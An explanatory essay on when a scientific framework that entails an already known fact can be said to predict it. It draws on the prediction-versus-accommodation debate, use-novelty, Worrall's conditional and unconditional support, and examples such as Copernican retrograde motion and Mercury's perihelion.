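# When a framework that entails a known property can be said to predict it

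## Predicting, retrodicting and accommodating a known fact

A scientific theory often entails facts that people knew long before it existed. Its supporters sometimes say that it "predicts" such a fact and offer the fact as evidence that the theory is true. Some string theorists, for instance, say that string theory predicts gravity. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about how strongly such facts support a theory, mostly under the heading of prediction versus accommodation.

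When a theory entails a property that was already known, the agreement can look like strong evidence for the theory or like none at all. If the theory could not survive without the property, then the agreement does not come from a late adjustment, which seems to count in the theory's favour. But because everybody already knew about the property, nobody would have bothered to publish a theory that lacked it. The theories still under discussion will therefore all have it, including the false ones.

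The claim comes up most often about frameworks. A framework is a general theory with a core of claims that all its versions share, and researchers add to this core to get more specific theories. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) gives an example from human biology. People who grow up in harsh conditions tend to be small. One framework treats the smallness as an adaptation to those conditions, and a rival framework treats it as damage, much as a doctor would. Neither is easy to test on its own. The adaptationist framework becomes testable when someone adds an auxiliary assumption, a further claim needed to derive a particular consequence from the core. For example, if smaller people need less food, they should do better than larger people when food is scarce, which researchers can check. Both sides already knew about the smallness itself, though.

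### Three ways to agree with a fact

In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes asks the reader to imagine choosing between two financial advisors. Each has a detailed account of what moves the prices of certain investments, and both accounts fit the prices of the past five years. The first advisor gave his account before the five years began. The second gave hers afterwards, and the client suspects that she shaped it to fit the price record. Many people would hire the first advisor.

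Another advisor in the story also finished her account after the five years were over, but she worked it out from much older records and didn't look at the recent prices until she was done. Her account fitted them.

The advisor who spoke early made an advance prediction, because he stated a consequence of his account before anyone knew whether it was true. The advisor who worked from older records made a retrodiction, because the consequence was already known but she had not used it to build her account. The advisor who shaped her account around the recent prices produced an accommodation, which is agreement with a fact that the theorist used to build or adjust the theory.

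An advance prediction is made before the fact is known. Retrodiction and accommodation both come afterwards, and they differ in whether the theorist used the fact to build the account. Philosophers call a fact "use-novel" if the theorist did not use it, whenever it became known. The client can't tell the retrodiction from the accommodation, because both women arrive with a finished account and a record that fits it. Anyone who hears that a theory predicts something familiar is in the same position. The theory's supporters can be claiming at most a retrodiction, and a sceptic will suspect an accommodation.

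Writers use "predict" in different ways. Barnes notes that in common usage, a theory predicts something if it entails it, regardless of dates or anybody's intentions. Most philosophers now working on the subject also consider whether the theory was designed to fit the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis predicts data if it fits them and nobody designed it to do so. On this definition, Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, although astronomers had known about the shift well before. The philosopher Roger White made the same distinction in 2003. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains it, a theorist accommodates a datum if she designed her theory to entail it. White counts any other true consequence of the theory as a prediction,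 so his term covers both advance predictions and retrodictions.

Another variant, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, ties prediction to what the predictor knows. Someone who claims that an event must have happened, without knowing that it did, makes a prediction even if other people already know. In a 2014 blog post, *Why do we say prediction when we really mean postdiction?*, a physicist counted eleven places in their own latest paper with wording like "our model predicts", all about quantities that somebody had already observed. The physicist recommends "postdiction" or "retrodiction" for explaining known phenomena, and adds that theorists usually choose their models and approximations on a hunch about what will give the answer they want. Philosophers would call much of that accommodation. So a physicist who concedes that a result is "only a retrodiction" may mean that the fact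 was already known, or that the theorist chose the model with that fact in mind.

### The dispute over prediction

The dispute grew out of an older one about whether scientists may postulate unobservable things. In 1749 David Hartley proposed that a subtle fluid fills the brain and nerves and carries vibrations through them, and he used it to explain sleep, memory, paralysis, taste and much else. According to Barnes, his critics objected that explaining already known facts was too easy, because the physics of Descartes, the physiology of Galen and the astronomy of Ptolemy could do it equally well with suitable adjustments.

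A different sort of case arose in 1819 from an essay on the wave theory of light that Augustin Fresnel had submitted to a competition of the French Academy. Poisson, one of the judges, showed that the theory had an apparently absurd consequence, that the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its centre. Arago ran the experiment and found the spot. Historians still disagree about how much the spot persuaded physicists, but John Herschel and William Whewell concluded that hypotheses about unobservable things are legitimate when they lead to previously unknown phenomena. Syrjänen (2022) recounts in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that Whewell went further in 1840, arguing that a theory must be true if it predicts facts of a different kind from those its maker had in mind, since no accident could produce such "an extraordinary coincidence".

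John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should lay no great stress on them. According to the historian Larry Laudan, whom Barnes follows, Whewell and Herschel stated as a rule that a prediction should count for more, but never explained why. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce, Duhem and Kuhn among the rule's supporters, and Mill and Keynes as opponents.

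The opposing argument comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He starts from Bode's law, a numerical rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. Supposing that the rule holds for seven planets, he asks whether it is more probable if someone proposed it after seeing six and the seventh then confirmed it than if someone proposed it after seeing all seven. Charles Sanders Peirce had given a reason to think so. Any collection of objects shares some feature that nothing else has, so anyone who looks for a pattern will always find one. He illustrated this with a rule drawn from the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary. Keynes also discusses a chemical example. The densities of diamond, graphite and charcoal, about 3.48, 2.29 and 1.88, are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, the atomic weight of carbon.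 Lyon Playfair thought this made it probable that other elements follow the same pattern.

Keynes agrees that these inductions are bad, but he thinks this is because they rest on very few instances and have no connection with the rest of what we know, not because of when they were made. The rule about poets seems absurd because we already know that nothing of the kind governs how long poets live, and guessing the rule in advance would not have made it any better.

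Prediction looks impressive because people who propose a hypothesis before looking at the data usually have some ground for it in earlier knowledge. If the data then agree, the hypothesis is supported by both the earlier ground and the agreement, while a hypothesis read off the data is supported only by the agreement. An onlooker who forgets the earlier ground will attribute the extra support to the order of events. Keynes therefore calls the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". If the hypothesis was a mere guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing. Keynes likewise holds that the daily success of the *Nautical Almanack*'s tables is excellent evidence for the laws of dynamics because the tables cover so many different cases on one uniform principle, not because they were published in advance.

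This account of why prediction impresses people is hard to fault, but it depends on onlookers being able to see the earlier grounds and judge how good they were. If they cannot, the order of events may be the best information they have.

Karl Popper instead used prediction to tell science from pseudoscience. He thought that the defenders of Marx's theory of history and of Freudian psychoanalysis could adjust their explanations after the fact to cover any event, whereas a scientific theory can be refuted. Popper wrote in 1963 that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail without the theory. By that standard a known property is a poor test, since nobody expected it to be absent. But Popper's view only partly supports Whewell's. Popper thought that a theory that passes a risky test has only avoided refutation. He denied that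 evidence can show a theory to be true or even probable, so he could not hold that predictions make it more probable than accommodations do.

Imre Lakatos applied the demand for risk to research programmes, which are similar to frameworks. He described a programme as a hard core that its members never give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust as results come in. He held that a programme makes progress only if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. At first, in 1970, he required a new fact to be improbable or even forbidden in the light of earlier knowledge.

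Taken literally, this rules out every property that was known beforehand, and critics quickly objected that it was too strict. Mercury's orbit was again the example. Its shift had been on record for decades, yet scientists still counted it as powerful support for general relativity. Syrjänen notes that Lakatos himself retreated and allowed that explaining an old fact in a new way could count. Most philosophers stopped asking when a fact became known and began asking whether the theorist had used it to build the theory.

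### Strong and weak predictivism

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. The labels "strong" and "weak" predictivism go back to Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists hold that it is a sign of something else that is better, such as a sound method or a theory free of contrivances. Hitchcock and Sober propose that it is a sign of the absence of overfitting, the error of matching the noise in a data set along with the pattern.

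Suppose a client of the two financial advisors can read both accounts in full, understands markets perfectly, and knows all the evidence that either advisor had. Weak predictivists think she no longer needs to consider when each advisor gave his account, because she can directly inspect whatever the dates were a sign of. Strong predictivists think she should still prefer the advisor who spoke early.

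Dellsén thinks strong predictivism gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated, and most recent writers agree with him. Almost no one still holds the even more extreme view that accommodated evidence gives no support at all. Dellsén argues against it with an example in which a hypothesis predicts a long run of data and someone then revises it to accommodate one more result. On that view, the revised version would have no support, because it was made to fit all the data, while the less adequate original would keep all of its support. Strong and weak predictivism are not always easy to tell apart in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that White presents his view as a strong one, but Dellsén lists him among the weak predictivists.

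Despite his scorn, Keynes ends up close to the weak position. If people who propose a hypothesis early usually have grounds for it, then the early date is a sign of such grounds. This also makes sense of the story that opens Douglas and Magnus's survey. A scientist secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then announces that her theory predicts this evidence, which turns up again. Most people feel that she has cheated, and that the cheating goes beyond misrepresenting when she got the evidence. Strong predictivists say she has claimed support that her theory lacks. Weak predictivists can say that she has misled her colleagues, who will infer that she had earlier grounds or a reliable method when she may have had neither.

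### Priors, posteriors and likelihood ratios

Probability theory puts the dispute in a form that allows some arithmetic. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before one takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior probability is how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses: it is the probability of the evidence if one of them is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule connects the three. For a theory T, a rival R and evidence E,

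P(T given E) / P(R given E) = P(T) / P(R) × P(E given T) / P(E given R).

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the lights go out in a woman's kitchen one evening. Either the whole street has lost power or only her own fuse has blown, which she thinks is three times as likely. The prior probability of a power cut is therefore 1/4. She then sees that her neighbour's windows are dark. A power cut would make that certain. If only her fuse has blown, the probability of dark windows is 1/5, because the neighbour is out one evening in five. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/5, or 5. It turns prior odds of 1 to 3 into posterior odds of 5 to 3, so the probability of a power cut rises to 5/8.

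Her own dark kitchen is also evidence, but the power-cut and fuse hypotheses both entail and explain it. Its probability is 1 on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Keynes's argument can be restated in these terms. Suppose two hypotheses each have a single rival, and the evidence is five times as probable on each hypothesis as on its rival. The first hypothesis had independent grounds, so its prior was 1/4 and its posterior is 5/8. The second is a pattern that somebody noticed in a column of figures, with no other support. If its prior was 1/20, its posterior is 5/24, or about 21 per cent. The same likelihood ratio leaves the first hypothesis more probable than not and the second still improbable. The calculation does not use the date on which anyone proposed either hypothesis, though that date may be a clue to the prior.

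### Four questions to ask

A claim that a framework predicts an already known property raises four questions. They are best answered in order, because a bad answer to an early one can be enough to reject the claim.

1. Does the core of the framework entail the property? If it follows only with the help of an auxiliary assumption that someone could have chosen otherwise, the credit may belong to the assumption.
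2. Did the people who built the framework use the property? They may have aimed at it openly, or they may have used it to settle a free parameter, a quantity or choice that the core leaves open.
3. Do the rivals entail it too? If they do, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the dark kitchen, and the property gives no reason to prefer this framework to them.
4. Does the way its builders arrived at the framework tell us anything more? A strong predictivist will always say that it can. For a weak predictivist it depends on how much remains hidden once the other three questions have their answers.

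## Checking that the framework itself entails the property

By themselves, general theories entail very little about what we will observe. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a theory has observable consequences only when combined with further claims about the circumstances, the instruments and so on. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, illustrates this with the theory that light consists of particles. That theory entails nothing about the shadow of a disk without assumptions about how fast the particles move and what forces act on them near the edge. So anyone who says their framework entails a known property is relying on extra premises, and the first step is to identify them.

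### Writing out the derivation

One way to check is to list premises, one to a line, until the property follows by logic alone, and then label each as core, auxiliary assumption or fitted parameter (a free parameter whose value was taken from data). A premise isn't core if a supporter could replace it and keep the framework. The label for a fitted parameter also names the data used, because a value taken from the property itself makes the derivation circular.

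The motion of Mars is a good example. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars from night to night. Roughly every two years it slows down, stops, moves westward for a couple of months, stops again and resumes its eastward course. Astronomers have known about this retrograde motion since antiquity. In the system that Copernicus published in 1543, it follows from two premises:

1. The Earth and Mars travel round the Sun in the same direction, with the Earth on the smaller orbit (core).
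2. The Earth moves faster than Mars (fitted parameter).

Every so often the Earth overtakes Mars on the inside, and Mars appears to move backwards, as a slower car does when seen from a faster one.

The second premise is easy to get wrong. Crupi (2025), who defends the Copernican case, treats retrograde motion as following from the core as soon as we know that a planet exists. In his version of the core, planets further out take longer to go round the Sun. This guarantees that the Earth laps Mars, but not that Mars ever appears to go backwards. Mars's orbit is about 1.52 times the size of the Earth's. If Mars took 1.4 years to go round instead of 1.88, the Earth would still lap it every three and a half years, but Mars would be moving faster than the Earth and would never appear to go backwards.

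Copernicans can work out the planets' speeds without using the retrograde motion. They get Mars's period, 1.88 years, from the average time it takes to go round the sky. They get the size of its orbit from the time it takes to move from opposition, when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, to a right angle from the Sun. This takes about 106 days, which makes the orbit 1.52 times the size of the Earth's if both are circles. Mars's speed is then 1.52/1.88, or about 0.81, of the Earth's, so Mars must appear to go backwards when the Earth passes it.

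Ptolemy's system, from the second century AD, keeps the Earth still. If Mars went round the Earth on a single circle, it would always drift eastward. Ptolemy therefore put it on an epicycle, a small circle whose centre travels along the larger one:

1. The Earth stands still and Mars moves round it on some combination of circles (core).
2. One of these circles is an epicycle (auxiliary assumption).
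3. The epicycle is large enough, and turns fast enough, to carry Mars backwards at times (fitted parameter).

This derivation is as valid as the Copernican one. But astronomers who believed in a stationary Earth had no reason to include an epicycle other than the planet's irregular motion, which is most obvious when the planet moves retrograde.

### Empty entailments

A derivation can be valid but worthless because the property is already part of what the words mean. Greek astronomers called the planets "wanderers" because they move among the stars. If "planet" means "wanderer", every theory of planets entails that planets wander. Replacing each term with its definition exposes the problem, since the prediction becomes "wandering bodies wander". Crupi avoids this by counting as a planet any major body in the sky other than the Sun, the Moon and the fixed stars, a definition that leaves open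 how the body moves.

Someone may also have added the property to the theory. For any theory T and any statement E, the larger theory "T and E" entails E, even if T is about what the Moon is made of and E describes the retrograde motion of Mars. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking paradox. It is a paradox because the larger theory does become more probable when E turns out to be true. Suppose T has a probability of 1/10, E has a probability of 1/2, and the two are independent. The probability of "T and E" rises from 1/20 to 1/10 once E is certain, but the probability of T stays at 1/10.

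Nelson Goodman called such combinations arbitrary conjunctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, establishing one part of an arbitrary conjunction gives no credibility to the other parts. Gerhard Schurz bases his theory of confirmation on a similar idea. As Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz summarise it in their *Introduction* (2014) to a journal issue on novel predictions, evidence genuinely confirms a theory only if it raises the probability of some part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence.

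One can delete the property from the premises and see whether it still follows. This is harder when someone has added it within a conditional, such as "if the Moon is made of cheese, then Mars moves backwards at times". Crupi knows that such conditionals could trivialise his criterion of support but doesn't attempt a formal repair.

### Auxiliaries chosen for the purpose

More often, the property follows from the framework plus an auxiliary assumption that somebody chose in order to derive it. Worrall's favourite example is the naturalist Gosse, who proposed that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. Creationists who think that the world began in 4004 BC can use this assumption to account for any fossil. Similarly, some defenders of the particle theory of light postulated forces near the edges of objects to explain the patterns that wave theorists had predicted.

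People call such assumptions "ad hoc", but they don't always mean the same thing. In ordinary English the phrase only means that someone introduced the assumption to deal with a specific problem. For Popper, an assumption was ad hoc if, in addition, nobody could test it independently of that problem. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar distinguished three senses, all of which apply to a modified version of an earlier theory:

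- The new version is *ad hoc₁* if it has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor.
- It is *ad hoc₂* if nobody has verified any of its novel consequences, either because nobody has tested them or because they failed.
- It is *ad hoc₃* if the modification goes against the spirit of the programme's heuristic, which is its plan for developing new versions.

Gosse's proposal is ad hoc in Popper's sense and in Zahar's first two. Chemists who thought that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston proposed that it has negative weight, because some materials get heavier when they burn. Their proposal is ad hoc in something close to Zahar's third sense, because it clashed with what they believed about every other substance.

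Being ad hoc in the ordinary sense is not a fault. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory gave it, Adams and Leverrier proposed an unknown planet solely to explain the deviation, and worked out where it would have to be. Astronomers could look for the planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Until then the hypothesis was ad hoc₂, but it soon became one of the most famous successes of Newtonian physics.

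### Building a version without the property

A framework may also fit the absence of the property just as well as its presence. Schurz argues that if a general theory can be made to fit every possible outcome of an experiment, no outcome can confirm it.

The test is to imagine that the property is absent and try to build a version of the framework that fits. Every core premise has to stay, but the auxiliary assumptions and fitted parameters can change. If such a version exists, the framework itself doesn't entail the property. It is easy to build one for Ptolemy's system and retrograde motion. Without the epicycle, or with a slower one, Mars always drifts eastward, and the version without the epicycle is simpler than the original. Creationists could likewise build a version of their framework in which rocks contain no fossils.

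Avoiding retrograde motion is harder in Copernicus's system but still possible. Worrall imagines that Mars sits on an epicycle that stays still until the Earth begins to overtake, then turns just enough to cancel the apparent backward motion. He calls this assumption "monstrous", but it is consistent and keeps both planets circling the Sun. So the Copernican core alone doesn't strictly entail retrograde motion. A core entails a property on its own only if no assumption consistent with it would remove the property, and hardly any framework meets that standard.

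The version with an imaginary Mars whose period is 1.4 years lacks retrograde motion and is less contrived, since it needs only a different speed. However, this Mars would take the wrong amount of time to go round the sky, which anyone can check without knowing about retrograde motion. Once such observations have fixed the planets' speeds, the only remaining versions without retrograde motion are contrived.

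The test therefore gives a comparison more often than a yes or no. If we can remove the property by resetting a parameter that nothing else constrains, the framework merely permits the property. If removing it requires an assumption that nobody would accept on other grounds, the framework's supporters can fairly say that the framework entails the property, given natural auxiliary assumptions. What counts as natural is a matter of judgement, and supporters will tend to find every version without the property contrived, so it is better to let a sceptic try to build one.

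### Conditional and unconditional support

A fitted parameter doesn't always make a derivation worthless. Worrall shows what it can and can't do with the wave theory of light. The core of this theory is that light consists of waves in an elastic medium. It leaves open the wavelength of any particular light, such as the yellow light of a sodium lamp. A nineteenth-century physicist could measure this by shining the light through two narrow slits onto a screen, where it produces bright and dark bands called fringes. According to the wave theory,

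X / √(X² + D²) = λ / d

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. With slits half a millimetre apart and the screen a metre away, X is about 1.18 millimetres, so λ is about 0.00059 millimetres.

Once the physicist puts this wavelength back into the theory, the theory entails the spacing of the fringes. But a different spacing would only have led the physicist to a different wavelength. Worrall says that the spacing therefore gives *conditional* support. It gives people who already accept the wave theory conclusive reason to accept the version with this wavelength, but it gives people who doubt that light is a wave no new reason to believe it. Fossils likewise give people who are already creationists a good reason to accept Gosse's version of creationism.

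*Unconditional* support also applies to the general theory. In Worrall's notation, T is the general theory, T′ is a specific version of it and e is the evidence. Support is conditional when T and e together entail T′. It is unconditional when T′ entails e and T leads to T′ independently of e. For Worrall, this independence depends on whether a theorist needed e to get from T to T′, not on whether she used it.

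One way to get unconditional support is to fix the parameter with some data and then derive different data. Once the two-slit experiment has given the wavelength of sodium light, the wave theory entails the pattern that the same light will make after passing through a single slit. If the pattern appears, it supports the wave theory. Similarly, an experiment by Fresnel and Arago led wave theorists to conclude that light vibrates across its direction of travel. The experiment gave only conditional support to that version of the theory. But William Rowan Hamilton then derived new effects in crystals from that version, and when Humphrey Lloyd confirmed them, the wave theory as a whole gained support.

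Unconditional support can also come from evidence that "drops out" of the core with only natural auxiliaries. One example is the bright spot that Arago found at the centre of a disk's shadow. Light passing any part of the disk's rim travels the same distance to that point, so the waves arrive in step and reinforce each other. This is true for any wavelength, so nobody has to fit that open parameter to get the spot. Fresnel claimed that his theory needed no "secondary hypothesis". Worrall thinks this can't be literally true, for Duhem's reasons, but that the auxiliaries were natural enough to explain why Fresnel said it. A particle theorist would have had to choose forces that steer particles to exactly that point.

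The property must be stated precisely, because a single experiment can give both kinds of support. The two-slit experiment produces fringes and a particular spacing between them. The wave theory could have fitted other spacings, but would have had trouble with two overlapping patches of light and no fringes. So the existence of fringes supports the wave theory itself, and only their exact spacing was used to fix the wavelength. Schurz has a related reservation about Worrall's account, in that he would deny support to the general theory only if it could have fitted all the possible outcomes.

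Worrall doesn't claim a deep justification for his distinction. He relies on the intuition that it would be a miracle if an entirely wrong theory had successes of the unconditional kind, and he admits that this isn't much of an argument. The distinction is still useful for finding out which part of a theory a success could support.

### Objections to the Copernican example

Many historians doubt that retrograde motion gave anyone good reason to prefer Copernicus. Crupi traces this view from Duhem through Thomas Kuhn to Robert Westman's history of 2011. Kuhn wrote that each argument Copernicus offered cites an appearance that either system can explain. If so, the early Copernicans were right by luck. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius said in 1581 that Copernicus's success was no surprise, since an ingenious person can always find false premises that lead to a true conclusion.

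Crupi answers that ingenuity explains how someone could make a theory fit the known facts, but not why the core should connect those facts with each other. He proposes that a fact F strongly supports a theory T if F follows from T together with some other observable facts, does not follow from T alone, and is logically independent of those other facts. The frequency of retrograde motion meets this condition. If an outer planet takes P years to go round the Sun, the Earth laps it every

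1 / (1 − 1/P) years.

This gives about 2.14 years for Mars (orbital period 1.88 years), 1.09 for Jupiter (11.86) and 1.04 for Saturn (29.5). The slowest planets should therefore go backwards most often, and they do. A Ptolemaic astronomer has to set the speed of each planet's epicycle separately. Kepler seems to have meant this kind of connection in 1596, when he praised Copernicus's system for letting an astronomer "infer one phenomenon from another".

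This defence covers only the qualitative facts. Copernicus also used epicycles to get the planets' exact positions right, and Worrall agrees that much of that detail had to be put in by hand in both systems. Another critic, Neil Thomason, objected in 1992 that Copernicus wanted to explain retrograde motion from the start. That may be true of how he built his theory, but it doesn't change what the core entails.

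Thomason's other, more serious complaint is that defenders of Copernicus tend to pass over Tycho Brahe, who had the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. The planets have the same positions relative to the Earth in Tycho's system as in Copernicus's, so the same speeds lead to the same retrograde motion. Crupi replies that Tycho's system is only a detailed version of Ptolemy's, and that the core they share doesn't entail retrograde motion. This works if the core says only that the Earth stands still and everything else moves round it. But one could just as well take "the planets circle the Sun, which circles the Earth" as the core of a separate framework, and retrograde motion would then follow from it as naturally as it does from Copernicus's. Retrograde motion is good evidence that the planets circle the Sun, but we can't tell from it whether the Earth moves.

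Crupi himself raises the further puzzle that, by most accounts, few people accepted the Sun-centred system Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC, even though astronomers already knew the relevant facts. This is a problem for the view that scientists generally adopt the best-supported theory. It is less of a problem for the claim that the core entails the motion, because that claim depends on geometry.

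### Listing every forced consequence

The premises that lead to a welcome property usually lead to other things too. In 1600 a fair list for Copernicus would have included at least these:

| Consequence of the Copernican system | Had astronomers seen it? |
|---|---|
| Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go backwards when opposite the Sun | Yes |
| Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun | Yes |
| Among the outer planets, slower ones go backwards more often | Yes |
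| Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon | Not until 1610 |
| The stars shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves | Not until the 1830s |

The last of these effects, stellar parallax, was a problem for Copernicans. They said the stars were too far away for anyone to see the shift. They turned out to be right, but at the time this was an auxiliary assumption added to avoid an unwelcome consequence, and Ptolemy's system didn't need one like it. Someone who asked only about retrograde motion would have missed this extra assumption.

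All the listed consequences have to follow from a single set of premises. Supporters who use an auxiliary assumption to derive the known property, but drop that assumption when it implies something false, don't have one theory that fits both facts. In the extreme case, a framework contradicts itself and so entails every statement, including the known property. Checking that property alone would never reveal the contradiction.

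Consequences that nobody has checked yet belong on the list as well, because they may distinguish between frameworks that agree about everything already known. Nobody could see the phases of Venus with the naked eye, but Galileo saw them through his telescope in 1610. They ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement, in which Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, but not Tycho's, in which Venus circles the Sun.

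## Finding out whether the property was used to build the framework

A valid derivation shows that a property follows from the framework, but it doesn't show why the framework's builders chose premises with that consequence. They may have chosen them for other reasons and noticed the property afterwards, or they may have kept changing them until the property came out.

### From dates to use

Popper, and at first Lakatos, asked for what philosophers now call *temporal novelty*, which a fact has if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. Few philosophers still think this matters in itself. Suppose Arago had seen the bright spot a year before Fresnel wrote his essay, and Fresnel had never heard about it. The wave theory would still have entailed the spot, and it is hard to see why the spot would have supported the theory any less.

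Going by dates can also give a theorist too much credit. *On Novel Facts* (Carrier, 1988) mentions a case that Campbell and Vinci described. A rival theory predicts an effect that nobody has detected yet, and a theorist modifies her own theory to explain the same effect differently. When somebody detects the effect, it is temporally novel for her theory, although she modified the theory to explain it.

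Lakatos later conceded that an old fact could count as novel if a theory explained it in a new way. Zahar pointed out in 1973 that this was too generous. A new theory changes the way many of its terms connect with the world, so almost anything it implies about old facts is a new explanation. Zahar wanted a rule that gives Newton credit for Kepler's laws, Bohr for the pattern of colours in hydrogen's light and Einstein for Mercury's orbit, but gives no credit for adjusting a theory to fit the facts. He proposed to call a fact novel unless it was part of the problem the theorist was working on when she built the theory.

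According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that Zahar had conflated two ideas. Zahar's definition concerns what the theorist was trying to explain, but when he discussed Mercury he asked what Einstein had used in building his theory. A doctor may set out to explain a fever, reach a diagnosis from a blood test alone, and then find that the disease causes fever. The fever is *use-novel*, because she didn't rely on it to reach the diagnosis, but it is not *problem-novel*, because it was the problem she started with.

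Gardner preferred a stricter test, that the theorist didn't know the fact at all. People who know a fact may shape a theory to fit it without noticing. Carrier objects that outsiders would have to take the theorist's word for what she knew. Gardner trusted scientists' professional honesty, but colleagues can't check what someone knew the way they can check an experiment by repeating it. The test would also reward ignorance, since if two scientists proposed the same hypothesis on the same evidence, the one who knew less would get more credit. And a property that everybody already knows, as in the claims at issue here, can never pass the test.

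### The objection from biography

Use-novelty seems to make the support for a theory depend on what the theorist was thinking. Jarrett Leplin wrote in 1997 that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" don't seem to bear on a theory's standing in a way that could justify giving them such a central role. Alan Musgrave had complained in 1974 that the same theory would be judged differently depending on which route a scientist took to it. Barnes collects several such objections, including practical ones. Most scientists have to judge a theory long before historians study the archives, and scientific papers rarely describe the theorist's thinking except to settle who was first.

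Even the archives may not show which facts a scientist used to build a theory. Carrier's example is Lavoisier's theory of combustion. Historians have traced its origin to another chemist's experiments with sulphur and phosphorus, the disappearance of strongly heated diamonds, the gas that escapes when chemists extract metals from their oxides, a theory about gases in general, a question about acids, and the weight that metals gain on heating. On Zahar's rule, if Lavoisier started from the weight gain, the escaping gas can support his theory but the weight gain can't, and the reverse is true if he started from the gas. One of the historians, Thomas Hankins, concluded that we will never know exactly what started Lavoisier on this work.

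### What the theorist needed

A common reply is to ask which facts a theorist needed to build the theory, rather than which she used. Worrall's idea of unconditional support already works like this. In 2001 he and Eric Scerri wrote that a fact is novel if there is a path to the theory that doesn't presuppose it, even if nobody has taken that path. Mario Alai calls this *essential use-novelty*. Whether a fact is novel in this sense doesn't depend on who proposed the theory, so Lavoisier's biography no longer matters.

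Carrier thinks that a purely logical version of this test gives clear answers only in easy cases. A theorist can't have needed a fact that nobody knew, and she always needs data to fix a free parameter, but many known facts fall somewhere between these cases. Votsis and colleagues report a different criticism, made by Samuel Schindler, who finds two separate accounts in Worrall's work, one about use and one about parameters, and rejects both. The two accounts can give different verdicts, since a theorist may let a fact guide her choice of core without using it to fix a parameter. Hudson (2007), in *What's Really at Issue with Novel Predictions?*, is also dissatisfied with Worrall's defence of what he calls "timeless" predictivism, and argues for a "historicized" kind instead.

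Leplin tried to say exactly when the reasoning behind a theory needs a fact. On his account, we reconstruct that reasoning as a valid deduction from independently supported background assumptions. Then we weaken and simplify the premises as far as we can while the theory's basic hypotheses still follow. An observation satisfies Leplin's *independence condition* if at least one such reconstruction doesn't cite it, even in general terms.

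Richard Healey objected in 2001 that the weakest premises may always mention the observation. Suppose a theorist has two candidate theories, and a principle she believes rules out the second. Suppose the observation would have ruled out the second theory too. The premise "either the principle is true or the observation is" is weaker than the principle alone, but it still leaves only the first candidate. Under Leplin's rule, the theorist must use the weaker premise, which mentions the observation. If this can happen with every theory, no observation will ever count as novel. One could ban such artificial premises, but deciding which ones are artificial requires the same kind of judgement as deciding which auxiliary assumptions are natural.

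### What people endorsed, and on what evidence

Barnes asks on what evidence somebody endorsed the theory, and thinks it is a mistake to ask how anyone constructed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, endorsing a theory means publicly giving it a probability at least as high as the listener's, and high enough that the endorser gains credibility if the theory succeeds. A known consequence N has *endorsement novelty* relative to a person if that person endorsed the theory on evidence that included no observations of N.

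Barnes's endorsement-novelty can give the opposite answer to use-novelty. If a theorist gets an idea from N, distrusts it for years, and then endorses it for unrelated reasons, N is endorsement-novel even though she used N to come up with the idea. If another theorist builds her theory without N but won't endorse it until she has checked that it gives N, then N is not endorsement-novel. Barnes also likes that endorsement-novelty comes in degrees, because people can endorse a theory more or less strongly.

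He argues that predictive success confirms the predictor's background beliefs. The financial advisor in the earlier example worked from older records and didn't look at the recent prices. If she was confident in her account, she must have had some beliefs about markets that supported it. When the recent prices fit her account, they support those beliefs, which in turn support the account. An advisor who trusts her account only because it fits the recent prices has no such beliefs for the prices to confirm.

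Barnes supports this with two calculations. In both, Eva treats other scientists' opinions as evidence. Peter endorses a theory without relying on observations of N, while Alex relies on them. The two men can't be alike in every other respect, so Barnes gives them the same likelihood ratio in the first calculation and the same final probability for the theory in the second. Both times, Peter's endorsement leaves Eva more confident of the theory than Alex's does. Barnes assumes that both men's probabilities fit their evidence and beliefs, so the difference isn't due to any fudging by Alex.

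### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion is the point closest to the Sun. Newton showed that this point would stay still if the only force on the planet were a pull towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance. The other planets move the perihelion forward by about 530 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Leverrier found that the actual advance is larger than Newton's theory can explain. By 1915 astronomers put the unexplained part at 45 arcseconds a century, give or take 5, and the modern figure is 43.

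Einstein's letters and notes show that he had tried to explain Mercury's motion, contrary to Zahar's view that he never had and that the result was an unexpected bonus. On 24 December 1907, Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped his theory of gravitation would explain it, as Weinstein (2022) notes in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*.

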